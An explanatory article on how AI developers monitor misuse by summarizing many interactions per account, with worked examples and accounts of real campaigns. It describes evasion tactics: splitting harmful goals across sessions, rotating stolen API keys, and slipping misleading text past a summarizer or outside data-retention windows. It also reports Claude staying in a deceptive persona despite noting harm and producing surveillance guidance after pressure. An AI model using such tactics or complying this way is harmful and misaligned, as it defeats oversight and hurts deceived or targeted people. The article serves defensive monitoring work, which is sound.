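# Hierarchical summarization for detecting misuse across many AI interactions

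## What is hierarchical summarization of AI usage?

Hierarchical summarization is a way for an AI developer to monitor how customers use its model. A language model writes a short summary of each exchange with a customer. A model then reads many of those summaries together and writes a report on what the customer appears to be doing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the method to look for misuse.

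Their example is a request to click a button on a website. Suppose one account sends Claude this request 5,000 times in a week. The account might belong to a software company testing its checkout page, or to a click farm, which clicks on advertisements so that advertisers pay for visits no real customer made. Each request is harmless on its own and looks the same in both cases. The difference appears only when the requests are viewed together, because the software company's clicks all go to one unfinished shop, while the click farm's go to advertisements across hundreds of unrelated sites.

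Claude can click the button because of computer use, a model's ability to operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, or through a terminal. When Anthropic launched the feature in October 2024, its *Developing a computer use model* described a model that moves a cursor, clicks on the relevant places and types on a virtual keyboard.

An interaction is one prompt to a model and the model's response. It may be very long because it can include images and the output of tools. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, made up of one or more interactions that share a context. An account is the entity that the developer attributes interactions to and enforces its rules against. It can be a user, an organization, or an API key (the credential a program sends with its requests).

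How an account is defined can affect who loses access over suspicious activity. OpenAI asks businesses that build on its models to send a "safety identifier" with their requests so that it can trace activity to an individual end user. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off that user. Without identifiers, it may cut off the entire organization.

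Language models process text in tokens, which are roughly short words or pieces of longer ones, and the context window is the most tokens a model can process at once. The method is designed largely around this limit. According to Sumers and colleagues, one interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images, so a model can review only one at a time.

### Scoring one interaction at a time

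The usual tool for finding misuse is an interaction-level classifier, a model that labels or scores one prompt or response at a time as harmful or not. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Meta. It is a language model that is given a conversation and a numbered list of forbidden categories, such as illegal weapons, self-harm and criminal planning. It is trained to output "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the categories violated. The probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1.

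Classifiers have improved a good deal since then. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Anthropic that judges each response in the context of the conversation. A first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic, and a second stage that uses more examines whatever looks suspicious. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges; the previous generation's rate was 0.38%. But its output is still a verdict on one exchange, so a developer that wants to act against an account has to find a way to combine thousands of verdicts.

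The traditional way is a violation rate, the share of an account's interactions that the classifier flags:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

Here $n$ is the number of interactions, $s_i$ is the score of interaction $i$, and $t$ is the threshold above which the classifier flags an interaction. The bracketed term is 1 for a flagged interaction and 0 otherwise.

Microsoft and OpenAI both document versions of this. Microsoft gives businesses that run OpenAI models on its Azure service a dashboard that shows the number and ratio of abusive requests for each potentially abusive user, along with an "abuse score" from 0 to 1. To monitor those businesses itself, Microsoft combines how often its classifiers flag content, how severe that content is, and signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Automated reviewers, and sometimes human ones,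 then check the result. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account, whatever the subject, if the account has recently sent many requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology.

A raw count of flags penalizes heavy users. If a classifier flags one harmless exchange in 2,000, for example, an innocent account with 5,000 interactions will collect two or three flags by chance. The ratio of flags to interactions corrects for this, but it can miss an offender who also sends many harmless prompts. Ten harmful prompts among 20,000 harmless ones would raise the ratio by only 0.05 percentage points.

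The click farm gets past both. Sumers and colleagues trace the problem to the classifier reducing each interaction to a single number, which leaves out what a reviewer would need to see a pattern. Suppose the software tester and the click farm each make 5,000 clicks, and every click scores 0.01. With any sensible threshold, $v = 0$ for both. The average, the maximum, and anything else calculated from the scores are also the same, because the two lists of numbers are identical. Lowering the threshold would therefore flag both accounts or neither. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help either, since "harmless" is the correct label for each click. The facts that distinguish the accounts (which site, whose advertisement, what happened next) were in the interactions but were lost in scoring.

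Developers have other signals. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions comparing unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical usage. This comparison might well flag the click farm, but it would also flag the tester.

Sumers and colleagues also object that classifiers find only the harms their developers trained them to find. People could look for other harms by reading the traffic that no classifier flagged, but that raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale on which these models run. Inan and colleagues deliberately trained Llama Guard to consider only the list of categories it is given. For some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe".

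This complaint is weaker than it was in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented classifiers that interpret a developer's written policy as they classify, so covering a new harm can mean adding a paragraph to the policy instead of training a new model. (Llama Guard could already do some of this, since its users can put new categories in the prompt.) However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better, and that the policy-reading models can take a lot of time and computing power. Somebody also has to think of a harm before adding it to the policy. And these classifiers still miss patterns made up of actions that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as clicking a button.

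In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* put the case against separate scoring more strongly, arguing that it is "not sufficient" to analyze each interaction separately and then discard the data, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over multiple sessions and accounts. This is a product announcement that also defends the company's 30-day retention of customer data, and it offers no measurements. The reasoning holds at least for cases like the click farm, but it doesn't show how common such cases are.

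### Summaries of summaries

Hierarchical summarization produces a short written report instead of a single number. In the first stage, a model writes an interaction summary for each interaction, a structured note of a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. In the second stage, a model reads many of these notes together, usually all from one account, and writes a usage summary that describes the different kinds of activity and the harm they might do, citing representative interactions. The model also assigns a harm level, which is used for triage, or deciding which accounts a human reviewer should look at first. The model is given a description of known harms, but it is also instructed to flag plainly harmful activity that the description leaves out.

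Compressing each interaction into a short note lets a model compare many interactions at once. To use illustrative figures, a context window of 200,000 tokens has room for only one interaction of 150,000 tokens, but it can hold more than 600 notes of 300 tokens each. With 600 notes from the clicking account in one window, a model can detect that the sites have nothing in common except the advertisements.

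Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization alongside its classifiers, which are cheaper to run and can act during a conversation. By August 2025 it was using the technique for both computer use and potentially harmful cyber activity. Outside researchers also tried the two-stage approach on computer-using agents in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025). A related Anthropic system, Clio, groups together summaries from many users.

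Sumers and colleagues describe their method as an adaptation of earlier research on recursive summarization and decision-focused summarization, neither of which was about detecting misuse.

Recursive summarization was used to summarize texts too long for a model to read at once. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-3 family, which had a context window of 2,048 tokens, while their training books averaged over 100,000 words. They cut each book into chunks, had the model summarize every chunk, joined the summaries, and had it summarize those in turn until one summary of the whole book remained. Each step aimed to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. A person who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could trace it through the intermediate summaries to the original passage. Citations in a usage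 summary likewise let a reader trace a claim back to its source.

The weaknesses that Wu and colleagues reported also matter for monitoring. Errors in lower-level summaries compound at higher levels. A model working on one chunk can also misread it because it lacks context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The most awkward problem is information spread thinly through a book, such as small hints of growing resentment. Each hint is too minor for any chapter summary, even though the theme is prominent in the whole book. The misuse that hierarchical summarization is supposed to catch closely resembles this. The click farm is an easy case because every note records the same act, so the repetition survives compression. But a pattern of small, varied details survives only if the first-stage model has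 some reason to keep them.

To decide what a summary should keep, *Decision-Focused Summarization* (Hsu and Tan, 2021) proposes judging it by whether it leads to the same decision as the full text. If $f$ is a model that makes the decision, $X$ the full text and $\tilde{X}$ the summary, then $f(\tilde{X})$ should be close to $f(X)$. For example, a doctor assessing a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer may have little use for a summary of the medical notes that covers a knee injury, even if it represents the notes fairly.

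Hsu and Tan tested this on Yelp, using a restaurant's first ten reviews to predict its average rating after fifty. They trained $f$ on the full reviews, then selected sentences that produced nearly the same prediction, covered the range of opinion and avoided repetition. The mean squared error between predictions from the summaries and from the full reviews was 0.0005 for their method, against 0.34 and 0.37 for two standard summarizers. People also read short summaries of pairs of restaurants and guessed which one would end up with the better rating. They did better than chance with only one of the four methods compared, the decision-focused one.

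Anthropic's published method adopts the aim of Hsu and Tan's work more than its algorithm. Hsu and Tan selected existing sentences and had known outcomes to train on, whereas a monitoring model writes new text, following a prompt that specifies what to record. Their standard still applies well enough. A good interaction summary would lead a reviewer to the same verdict as the interaction itself.

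### Measuring a monitor

Four quantities describe how well any such system works. For example, suppose a developer has 1,000 accounts, 10 of which are misusing the model, and a monitor flags 28 of the 1,000 as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that misuse the AI, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of those accounts that the monitor flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags, 20 of 990, or about 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that actually misuse the AI, 8 of 28, or about 29%.

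People often confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 2% sounds like a monitor that is nearly always right, yet seven in ten of its flags point at innocent customers, simply because there are so many more innocent customers to flag. With base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If only one account in 1,000 is misusing the model and the monitor's error rates stay the same, precision falls to about 4%, so a reviewer will open about 25 flagged accounts for each real case.

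## Which harms show only across many interactions?

Hierarchical summarization takes more compute than scoring each interaction once. The extra compute is justified only for misuse that a careful reviewer would miss when reading one interaction at a time, such as harm by volume and decomposed misuse. Developers also hope that reading more interactions will expose harm that depends on facts outside the request, such as who is asking, and harm that nobody thought to list in advance, but it helps less reliably with these.

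### Harm by volume

Spam, click fraud and the mass creation of fake accounts all consist of acts that each do almost no harm, but the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of acts. A high count proves little by itself, so a reviewer also needs some fact that explains the repetition.

Sometimes that fact lies outside the developer's records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps. Claude played about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. A legitimate companion app could produce much the same traffic, but this studio advertised its service as fully human, and its customers believed they were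 talking to humans.

Anthropic's claim that the deception was not visible from inside any exchange seems a little too strong. The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated, which might make a reviewer curious. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

### Decomposed misuse

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe an attacker who wants something harmful, $T$, and divides it into parts $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ that each look harmless. The attacker asks for each part in a fresh session. If $S_j$ is everything that session $j$ contains, then

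$$T = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} c_i \quad\text{and}\quad T \not\subseteq S_j \text{ for every } j.$$

An attacker can split a harmful goal into parts and spread them across sessions so that no single session contains them all. The model starts each session with no memory of the others, while the attacker keeps the output from every session.

One of the test goals was a phishing kit, a set of tools for tricking people into revealing their passwords. The requests concerned a site migration, a password-reset email and the clean-up of some demo content. Together, they produced a page that captures passwords, an email to a chosen person and an innocent-looking link. Averaged over nine models and two such goals, attacks spread over separate sessions succeeded twice as often as attacks made in a single prompt.

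*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses a slightly looser definition: a sequence of requests that together can accomplish a harmful intent when none of them can individually. This includes attacks in which one request looks suspicious by itself, which an interaction-level classifier might catch without information from the other sessions. The attacks Isak and Dressman describe, whose parts look harmless, are harder to catch.

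The set notation leaves out how the parts fit together, which matters for innocent users. In an ordinary month, a web developer might build a login page, write code that sends email, and draft a password-reset message, which are most of the parts of a phishing kit. To tell the developer from a phisher, a reviewer would need evidence that the parts belong to one plan, such as an email that links to the page or output from one session that is used as input in another.

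Finding all the parts is difficult too. A reviewer can discover a click farm from a small sample because every interaction resembles the rest, but sampling rarely finds every part of decomposed misuse. Suppose an attacker hides five parts among 500 sessions and a reviewer has a 5% chance of reading each session. The chance of reading all five parts is $0.05^5$, or about one in three million, and the chance of reading even one is only 23%. A monitor that summarizes every session avoids this problem if the summaries keep the relevant details.

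The records of earlier parts must also still exist when the last part arrives. An attacker who waited two months between parts would evade a monitor that relied only on the 30 days of data that Anthropic keeps.

### Harm that depends on who is asking

A researcher described in Anthropic's September report used Claude to redesign a range of toxins computationally for a national research program. The researcher presented most of the work as therapeutic, and it may well have been. Anthropic's biology classifier let the work through, largely because it was built to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic was concerned because the work was a state research priority and the researcher asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher intended harm. It concludes that for advanced biology it needs information about the account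 and the institution behind it, because a classifier can't reliably infer intent from the science.

Employment fraud raises a similar problem, because help with a job looks much the same whether or not the employee is who they claim to be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) mentions one such scheme from North Korea.

Reading more of a user's interactions helps in these cases only if the user reveals the relevant facts. Otherwise the evidence must come from sign-up details, network addresses or public sources. In one influence operation, a French advertising agency had Claude write and rewrite political news for about 70 invented news sites. Investigators connected the sites through their shared hosting and saw signs of coordination when near-identical articles about Congo and Rwanda appeared within three minutes of one another. A usage summary could hardly have established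 that the newsrooms didn't exist, though it could have recorded that the account rewrote the same story in opposite political directions.

An account's past activity also provides context. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that when credentials are stolen, the thief's requests look ordinary one at a time, so the developer has to watch for behavior that is abnormal for that customer. One French-speaking hacktivist in the September report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, rotating among them to blend in with the owners' traffic. A usage summary of such an account would cover both the hacktivist and the owner, so it would be useful only if it separated their activity.

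### Harm that nobody listed

When Sumers and colleagues monitored computer use, their system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which their description of known harms didn't cover. They don't report whether detecting these attempts took one interaction or many. An unlisted harm can be obvious in a single request, so detecting it depends mainly on the instruction to look beyond the list, which a developer could also give to a model that reads one conversation at a time. Reading across interactions adds a chance to notice an unfamiliar pattern.

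The explosives example is also a fairly easy test, because any capable model can identify explosives as dangerous even if nobody put them on the list for this product. A harm unlike anything in the model's training would be much harder to recognize.

In the September report, Anthropic lists software development for conventional weapons among the new categories of misuse it has identified since November 2025. It attributes most of these cases to internal investigations, without mentioning summaries. It has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Human investigators can therefore also find an unlisted harm, and a classifier can then look for it in single requests.

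### Two espionage campaigns

The best-known real case of decomposed misuse is the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Their software used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to divide each intrusion into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses.

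A single session would probably have looked like a routine security test. Anthropic writes that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". This is believable for the early scans of a target's systems, but less so for the later stages, in which Claude created a hidden account for future access and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Companies that hire testers to break into their networks rarely ask them to sort data this way.

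Read together, the sessions showed the same operators attacking about 30 organizations in unrelated industries and several countries. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) This combination of targets, speed and stolen data would be very hard to explain innocently, although a real security testing firm might also work for several clients at once.

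Anthropic's only explanation of how it caught the campaign is that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. This suggests a signal that built up over time. Anthropic doesn't specify the signal, which could have been a count of classifier flags, a spike in traffic or a set of summaries. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, using Claude to help analyze the data.

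Detection also came too late for some victims. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* introduces a "harm window", which runs from the moment an agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. The definition covers a single record of an agent's actions, but it applies naturally to a campaign. The window had already closed for the organizations that GTG-1002 had robbed by then, so detection could protect only the remaining targets.

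The September 2026 report describes a larger campaign by a group called GTG-10007. Its members were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. They targeted roughly fifty organizations and took personal data from an education-technology company and a Southeast Asian government agency. A lead agent split the work of surveying targets and exploring breached networks among many subagents running in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so that one agent could resume a campaign where another had stopped.

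The group also looked for unknown flaws in security products and tested them in its own lab, as many security companies do. A reviewer who saw only those sessions would have had little reason to object. But the group separately tried to exploit some of the same products at government organizations around the world, and the research looks sinister only alongside those attempts. The same is true of the group's 13 agents that collected public material such as US military contract notices, a task that a think tank analyst might also automate.

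But because of the saved files, a session that resumed in the middle of an intrusion could begin with a list of victims and their stolen passwords already in view. That session may have been more incriminating by itself than one of GTG-1002's isolated tasks. This is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't describe individual sessions. An attacker who gives agents a memory for convenience may also give a reviewer context that a single session would otherwise lack.

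Anthropic says it "identified and investigated" GTG-10007 but doesn't say how. It doesn't mention hierarchical summarization in connection with either campaign, so the campaigns are evidence that this kind of misuse exists, but not that hierarchical summarization detects it.

### What a single conversation can reveal

Much serious misuse can be recognized from a single conversation, often because the user openly states the purpose. In one September conversation, a user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for coercive summonses and close monitoring. Staff of Iranian state propaganda institutions used VPNs to hide their location but repeatedly told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their roles were.

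A single request can reveal even an operation that depends on volume. A political operator in Kenya asked Claude for tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. An actor whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates put the same statement of purpose, a coordinated operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", into hundreds of sessions, so reading any one of them would have been enough to detect the operation.

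A single request can also start a wider investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had already blocked every exchange connected with the application, but investigators who followed up had to look beyond it to discover a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

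Single conversations reveal much less when users hide their purpose and the individual tasks have ordinary uses. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons split its software work across many sessions so that none revealed its full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

A Russian procurement manager's requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers also looked mundane one by one, which Anthropic says makes such activity particularly hard to identify. But the same person had Claude write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who happened to open one of those briefings would have needed little other evidence. A usage summary could still help by showing the briefings alongside the requests for price quotes, which could change how a reviewer reads those requests.

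Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer later divided the project into harmless-looking web-development tasks across smaller sessions. The work was also spread across 16 organizations registered on Claude, each with a single operator, so a summary of any one organization would have covered only a fraction of it. Connecting them requires a tool that works across accounts, such as Clio.

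No one knows how much misuse is invisible in single conversations. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts, was building offensive tools such as malware. Many of those requests were presumably recognizable on their own, although some of the Iranian developer's were not. But the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it overrepresents obvious misuse if such misuse is easier to catch. The September cases have a different bias, since Anthropic chose them as its most notable and novel and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

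## How does the pipeline turn one account's activity into a report?

In Anthropic's design, a model reads each original interaction only once and takes notes. Later steps use only those notes, until a person checks the result against a few of the original interactions. Sumers and colleagues call the design early research with room to improve.

### Writing a note on each interaction

The summarizing model receives the entire prompt and response, including any images. It is instructed to write a structured summary of the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and metadata such as the languages used.

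The model has to infer the intent, because people rarely explain why they want Claude to click a button. Outcomes matter more for computer use than for ordinary chat, since Claude's actions can spend money or publish a post. A good note therefore distinguishes requests Claude refused from those it carried out. Metadata takes up little space and can be useful in bulk. For example, if an account that has always worked in Portuguese switches to Russian, someone may have stolen its API key.

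To illustrate, suppose the click farm from the opening example sends Claude 400 requests in a little over half a day. An interaction summary for one of them might look like this:

> Interaction 117. Intent: open a recipe blog, click the banner at the top, stay on the next page for 23 seconds and close it. The user gave no reason. Outcome: the banner led to an insurance company's quote page. Claude waited, then closed the page without entering anything. Metadata: instructions and website in English. Harm: none apparent.

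Notes on the account's other requests would contain similar facts:

| Interaction | Website | What Claude clicked | Where it led | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Recipe blog | Banner | Insurance quotes | 23 seconds |
| 118 | Local newspaper | Banner | Car dealer | 41 seconds |
| 203 | Fishing forum | Sponsored link | Insurance quotes | 17 seconds |
| 264 | Song lyrics | Banner | Online casino | 36 seconds |

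The notes are useful only because they name the website, the advertiser and the wait. "The user asked Claude to click a link, and Claude clicked it" would also be accurate, but 400 notes like that would be no more informative than 400 identical classifier scores. But the developer has to decide what the notes should record before knowing which details will matter.

Anthropic doesn't publish the exact prompt, to reduce the risk of attacks on the summarizer. The summarizer reads text that a suspect wrote, so an attacker who knew which details it is told to record could leave them out, or add a sentence that leads the model to record an innocent purpose. But without the prompt, outsiders can't check whether the notes would keep the details that a particular kind of misuse depends on.

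A summary of a private conversation can reveal nearly as much as the conversation. So Anthropic applies the same access controls to summaries as to the original text, and only its Safeguards team uses the system.

### Combining the notes

If each of the 400 interactions contains 50,000 tokens, mostly screenshots, the account has produced 20 million tokens. That is 100 times the size of a 200,000-token context window. At 300 tokens each, the notes come to 120,000 tokens, which fit in one window with room to spare:

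$$\frac{400 \times 50{,}000}{400 \times 300} = \frac{20{,}000{,}000}{120{,}000} \approx 167$$

Sumers and colleagues usually group the notes by user. For the click farm, the usage summary might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

> Types of use: In 391 interactions, Claude clicks one advertisement, waits 15 to 45 seconds, and closes the page. These interactions cover 368 websites and at least 140 advertisers. In nine others, Claude updates a spreadsheet of clicks per website.  
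> Possible harm: The activity resembles click fraud. The websites have no subject in common, Claude records nothing about the advertisements, and the requested wait varies. A company checking that its clients' advertisements display properly would also visit many websites, but would have little reason to vary the wait.  
> Representative interactions: 117, 203 and 264 (clicks), 389 (spreadsheet).  
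> Harm level: high.

The model reaches this conclusion by comparing the notes. The 368 unrelated websites rule out the software tester, which leaves businesses with some reason to visit other people's advertisements. The waits are probably the strongest evidence. A wait of 23 seconds is unremarkable in a single note, but constantly changing waits look like an attempt to imitate human visitors. The spreadsheet suggests that someone wants to know how many clicks each website received, perhaps to charge for them.

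These records still don't prove misuse, because a researcher testing how well advertising networks detect fake clicks might produce the same ones. The model can't distinguish the two cases unless the researcher mentioned the study in a prompt.

Language models can miscount items in a long list, so the exact totals also need care. Since the notes are structured, an ordinary program could count the websites and give the totals to the model. Sumers and colleagues don't mention doing this.

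### Deciding what people should read

A large developer would have far more usage summaries than its staff could read, so Anthropic uses each summary's harm level to choose which ones staff see. The summarizer's prompt defines several tiers of harm and gives specific examples of behavior for each.

Sumers and colleagues don't list the tiers. A developer might define them as follows:

| Tier | Example |
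|---|---|
| None | Testing a checkout page on the customer's own website |
| Low | Creating a spare social media account |
| High | Running a click farm |
| Severe | Buying ingredients for explosives |

The instruction to flag harms outside the list also matters here, because a model that could only match activity to the examples might put anything unfamiliar in the lowest tier. The instruction lets the model reason by analogy and decide, for instance, that buying laboratory equipment under a false name belongs near the bottom row of the table.

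The model can assign a tier to a single interaction as well as to a whole pattern of usage. One attempt to buy ingredients for explosives deserves attention even if the account's other 399 interactions are ordinary office work. Each of the click farm's clicks, by contrast, would probably get "none", and only the usage summary would get "high".

A tier leaves out most of the information in the report, much as a classifier's score leaves out most of the information in an interaction. But here the reviewer receives the report as well as the tier.

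### Review and enforcement

A reviewer reads the usage summary first. If they agree that it points to a possible violation, they open the interactions it cites and a random sample of the account's other prompts.

The random sample lets the reviewer check the model's choice of examples. A model that wrongly labeled an account a click farm could still cite the few interactions that best fit that label. If the reviewer opened 20 of the 400 interactions at random, and advertisement clicks made up only half of the activity, the reviewer would almost certainly see that. But if only five interactions were unusual, the sample would miss all of them about three times in four, so the reviewer still depends on the model to detect rare events.

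The Safeguards team also compared the model's tiers with the reviewers' judgments, using precision and recall, and revised the prompt to improve the results.

When reviewers confirm a violation, Anthropic can warn the user or ban the account. It can also take the milder step of disabling computer use for accounts that show signs of misuse. The findings help Anthropic decide where it needs new classifiers. If click farms turned out to be common, for example, it might train a classifier to recognize instructions to click on advertisements and wait.

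Most bans probably don't involve such careful review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or nearly 7,900 a day. Spending ten minutes on each account would require more than 160 reviewers working eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many bans are automated. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for bans that began with a usage summary.

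### Where the cost lies

Nearly all the work is in reading the interactions. A model has to read 20 million tokens to write notes on the 400 interactions, and only 120,000 more to write the usage summary. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one, but the notes are so short that this adds little to the total. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the notes would cost $20.60 and the usage summary about 13 cents.

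Claude already had to process the same 20 million tokens to do the clicking for the customer. If the same model writes the notes, it reads everything again, so monitoring roughly doubles the amount of text the developer has to process. A summarizer that costs a tenth as much would add only about a tenth to the cost of serving the customer.

The developer could therefore save money by using a cheaper model for the notes and its best model for the usage summary, where paying ten times as much would add only a little over a dollar. But the better model couldn't recover anything the cheaper one had left out. Sumers and colleagues used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that introduced computer use, and human raters found nearly all its notes good enough for judging harm.

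Agents can make the first reading much more expensive. Programs that run them often resend the whole conversation with every request. If a session has 20 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens, the last prompt contains 50,000 tokens, but the 20 prompts together contain

$$2{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 525{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

Summarizing only the last prompt and its response could cut the reading by about 90%, if the program hadn't deleted earlier steps. Sumers and colleagues don't say how they handle the repetition between prompts.

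No customer needs the summaries immediately, so a developer can run the summarizer when it has computing power to spare. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), classifiers that examine traffic after the fact can similarly outperform real-time classifiers because they don't face the same limits on time and computation.

### Reading less

Sampling reduces the cost roughly in proportion. If the developer summarized 40 of the click farm's 400 interactions, the notes would cost about $2 and still show Claude clicking on advertisements across nearly 40 unrelated websites. The sample would have roughly a 40% chance of missing all nine spreadsheet updates, which would weaken but not destroy the case. Sampling works much less well for decomposed misuse.

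Anthropic trades coverage against cost when it monitors its own internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, a monitor built on Opus 4.6 reads every response with extended reasoning from common agent programs, but only 5% of responses in another category of traffic. A monitor that uses the newer Opus 4.8 reads 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents. These monitors don't cover customers' accounts, but the same trade-off applies there.

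The Opus 4.6 monitor also reads only the responses, not the prompts. This can greatly reduce the number of tokens it reads, because most of an agent's tokens are usually in its prompts. But it would risk missing the click farm, because Claude's response may contain little more than the screen coordinates of a click, while the advertisement appears only in the screenshot, which is part of the prompt. A response with extended reasoning might still describe the page.

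Another way to save money is to select the interactions with a cheaper method, as in the two-stage classifier of Cunningham and colleagues. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, describes a similar arrangement in the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Opus 5, where the first stage is a probe, a small detector that examines the model's internal activity.

A developer could put a similar filter in front of the summarizer. It would make more sense to filter by account than by harmful content, because a content filter would discard all of the click farm's requests. For example, the developer could summarize any account that makes more than 100 computer-use requests a day. This would include both the click farm and the software tester while skipping most other customers. It would also miss a patient attacker who sends ten requests a day, so the developer might want to also summarize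 a random sample of less active accounts.

### When the notes don't fit in one window

At 5,000 interactions a week, the click farm would reach 40,000 in eight weeks. A large company could reach that number through its API key in a day. The notes alone would then total 12 million tokens, 60 times the size of a 200,000-token context window.

The developer could divide the notes into 100 batches of 400 and have a model write a usage summary for each batch. If each summary is 1,000 tokens, the 100 summaries total 100,000 tokens, and a third stage can combine them into a final report. Anthropic's published design has only two stages, but adding a third is a natural extension, since Wu and colleagues summarized books in the same way.

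| | 400 interactions | 40,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the original interactions | 20 million | 2 billion |
| Tokens in the interaction summaries | 120,000 | 12 million |
| Usage summaries | 1 | 100 |
| Tokens in the usage summaries | 1,000 | 100,000 |

At the same illustrative prices, the cost of the first reading rises to $2,000, while the third stage costs about ten cents, so adding stages adds almost nothing to the total.

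Three stages would work well for the click farm. All 100 usage summaries would describe the same activity, and the final report could also describe how it changed over the eight weeks, such as which websites appeared or disappeared.

Rare details would be much harder to keep. A 1,000-token summary of 400 interactions averages 2.5 tokens per interaction. Suppose an attacker uses the same busy account to build a phishing kit, asking for the login page one week and the password-reset email two weeks later. If the developer batches the notes by date, the two requests will be in different batches. Each looks harmless on its own, so the model may leave both out of its summaries, and the third stage would then receive neither.

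Sorting the notes by subject before batching them would help, because requests about login pages and password emails would be more likely to end up in the same batch. The developer could also have the model keep a short list of unusual interactions in each usage summary, even if none seems harmful. Both measures depend on someone guessing which interactions might be related.

The final report should also cite the original interactions directly. If it cited only the usage summaries, a reviewer would have to follow citations through two layers to check a claim.

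### Do longer context windows make the notes unnecessary?

Sumers and colleagues compressed interactions because a model could review only one interaction at a time. Models have since become better at handling long texts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lists reasoning over long contexts among the model's strengths.

A monitoring model with a context window of one million tokens could read about 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, which might be everything a typical chat user wrote in several months. For such an account, the original reason for summarizing has largely gone. Reading the conversations directly also avoids losing details in a summary. Sumers and colleagues published no comparison between their summaries and direct reading, so it is hard to judge how large this advantage would be.

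Heavy use of agents fills the same window much sooner. The window holds only 20 of the click farm's 400 interactions, so reading them all would take 20 windows, and combining the results would be a form of hierarchical summarization. Longer windows also let agents work through longer tasks, so the interactions that a developer needs to monitor may grow along with the monitor's capacity.

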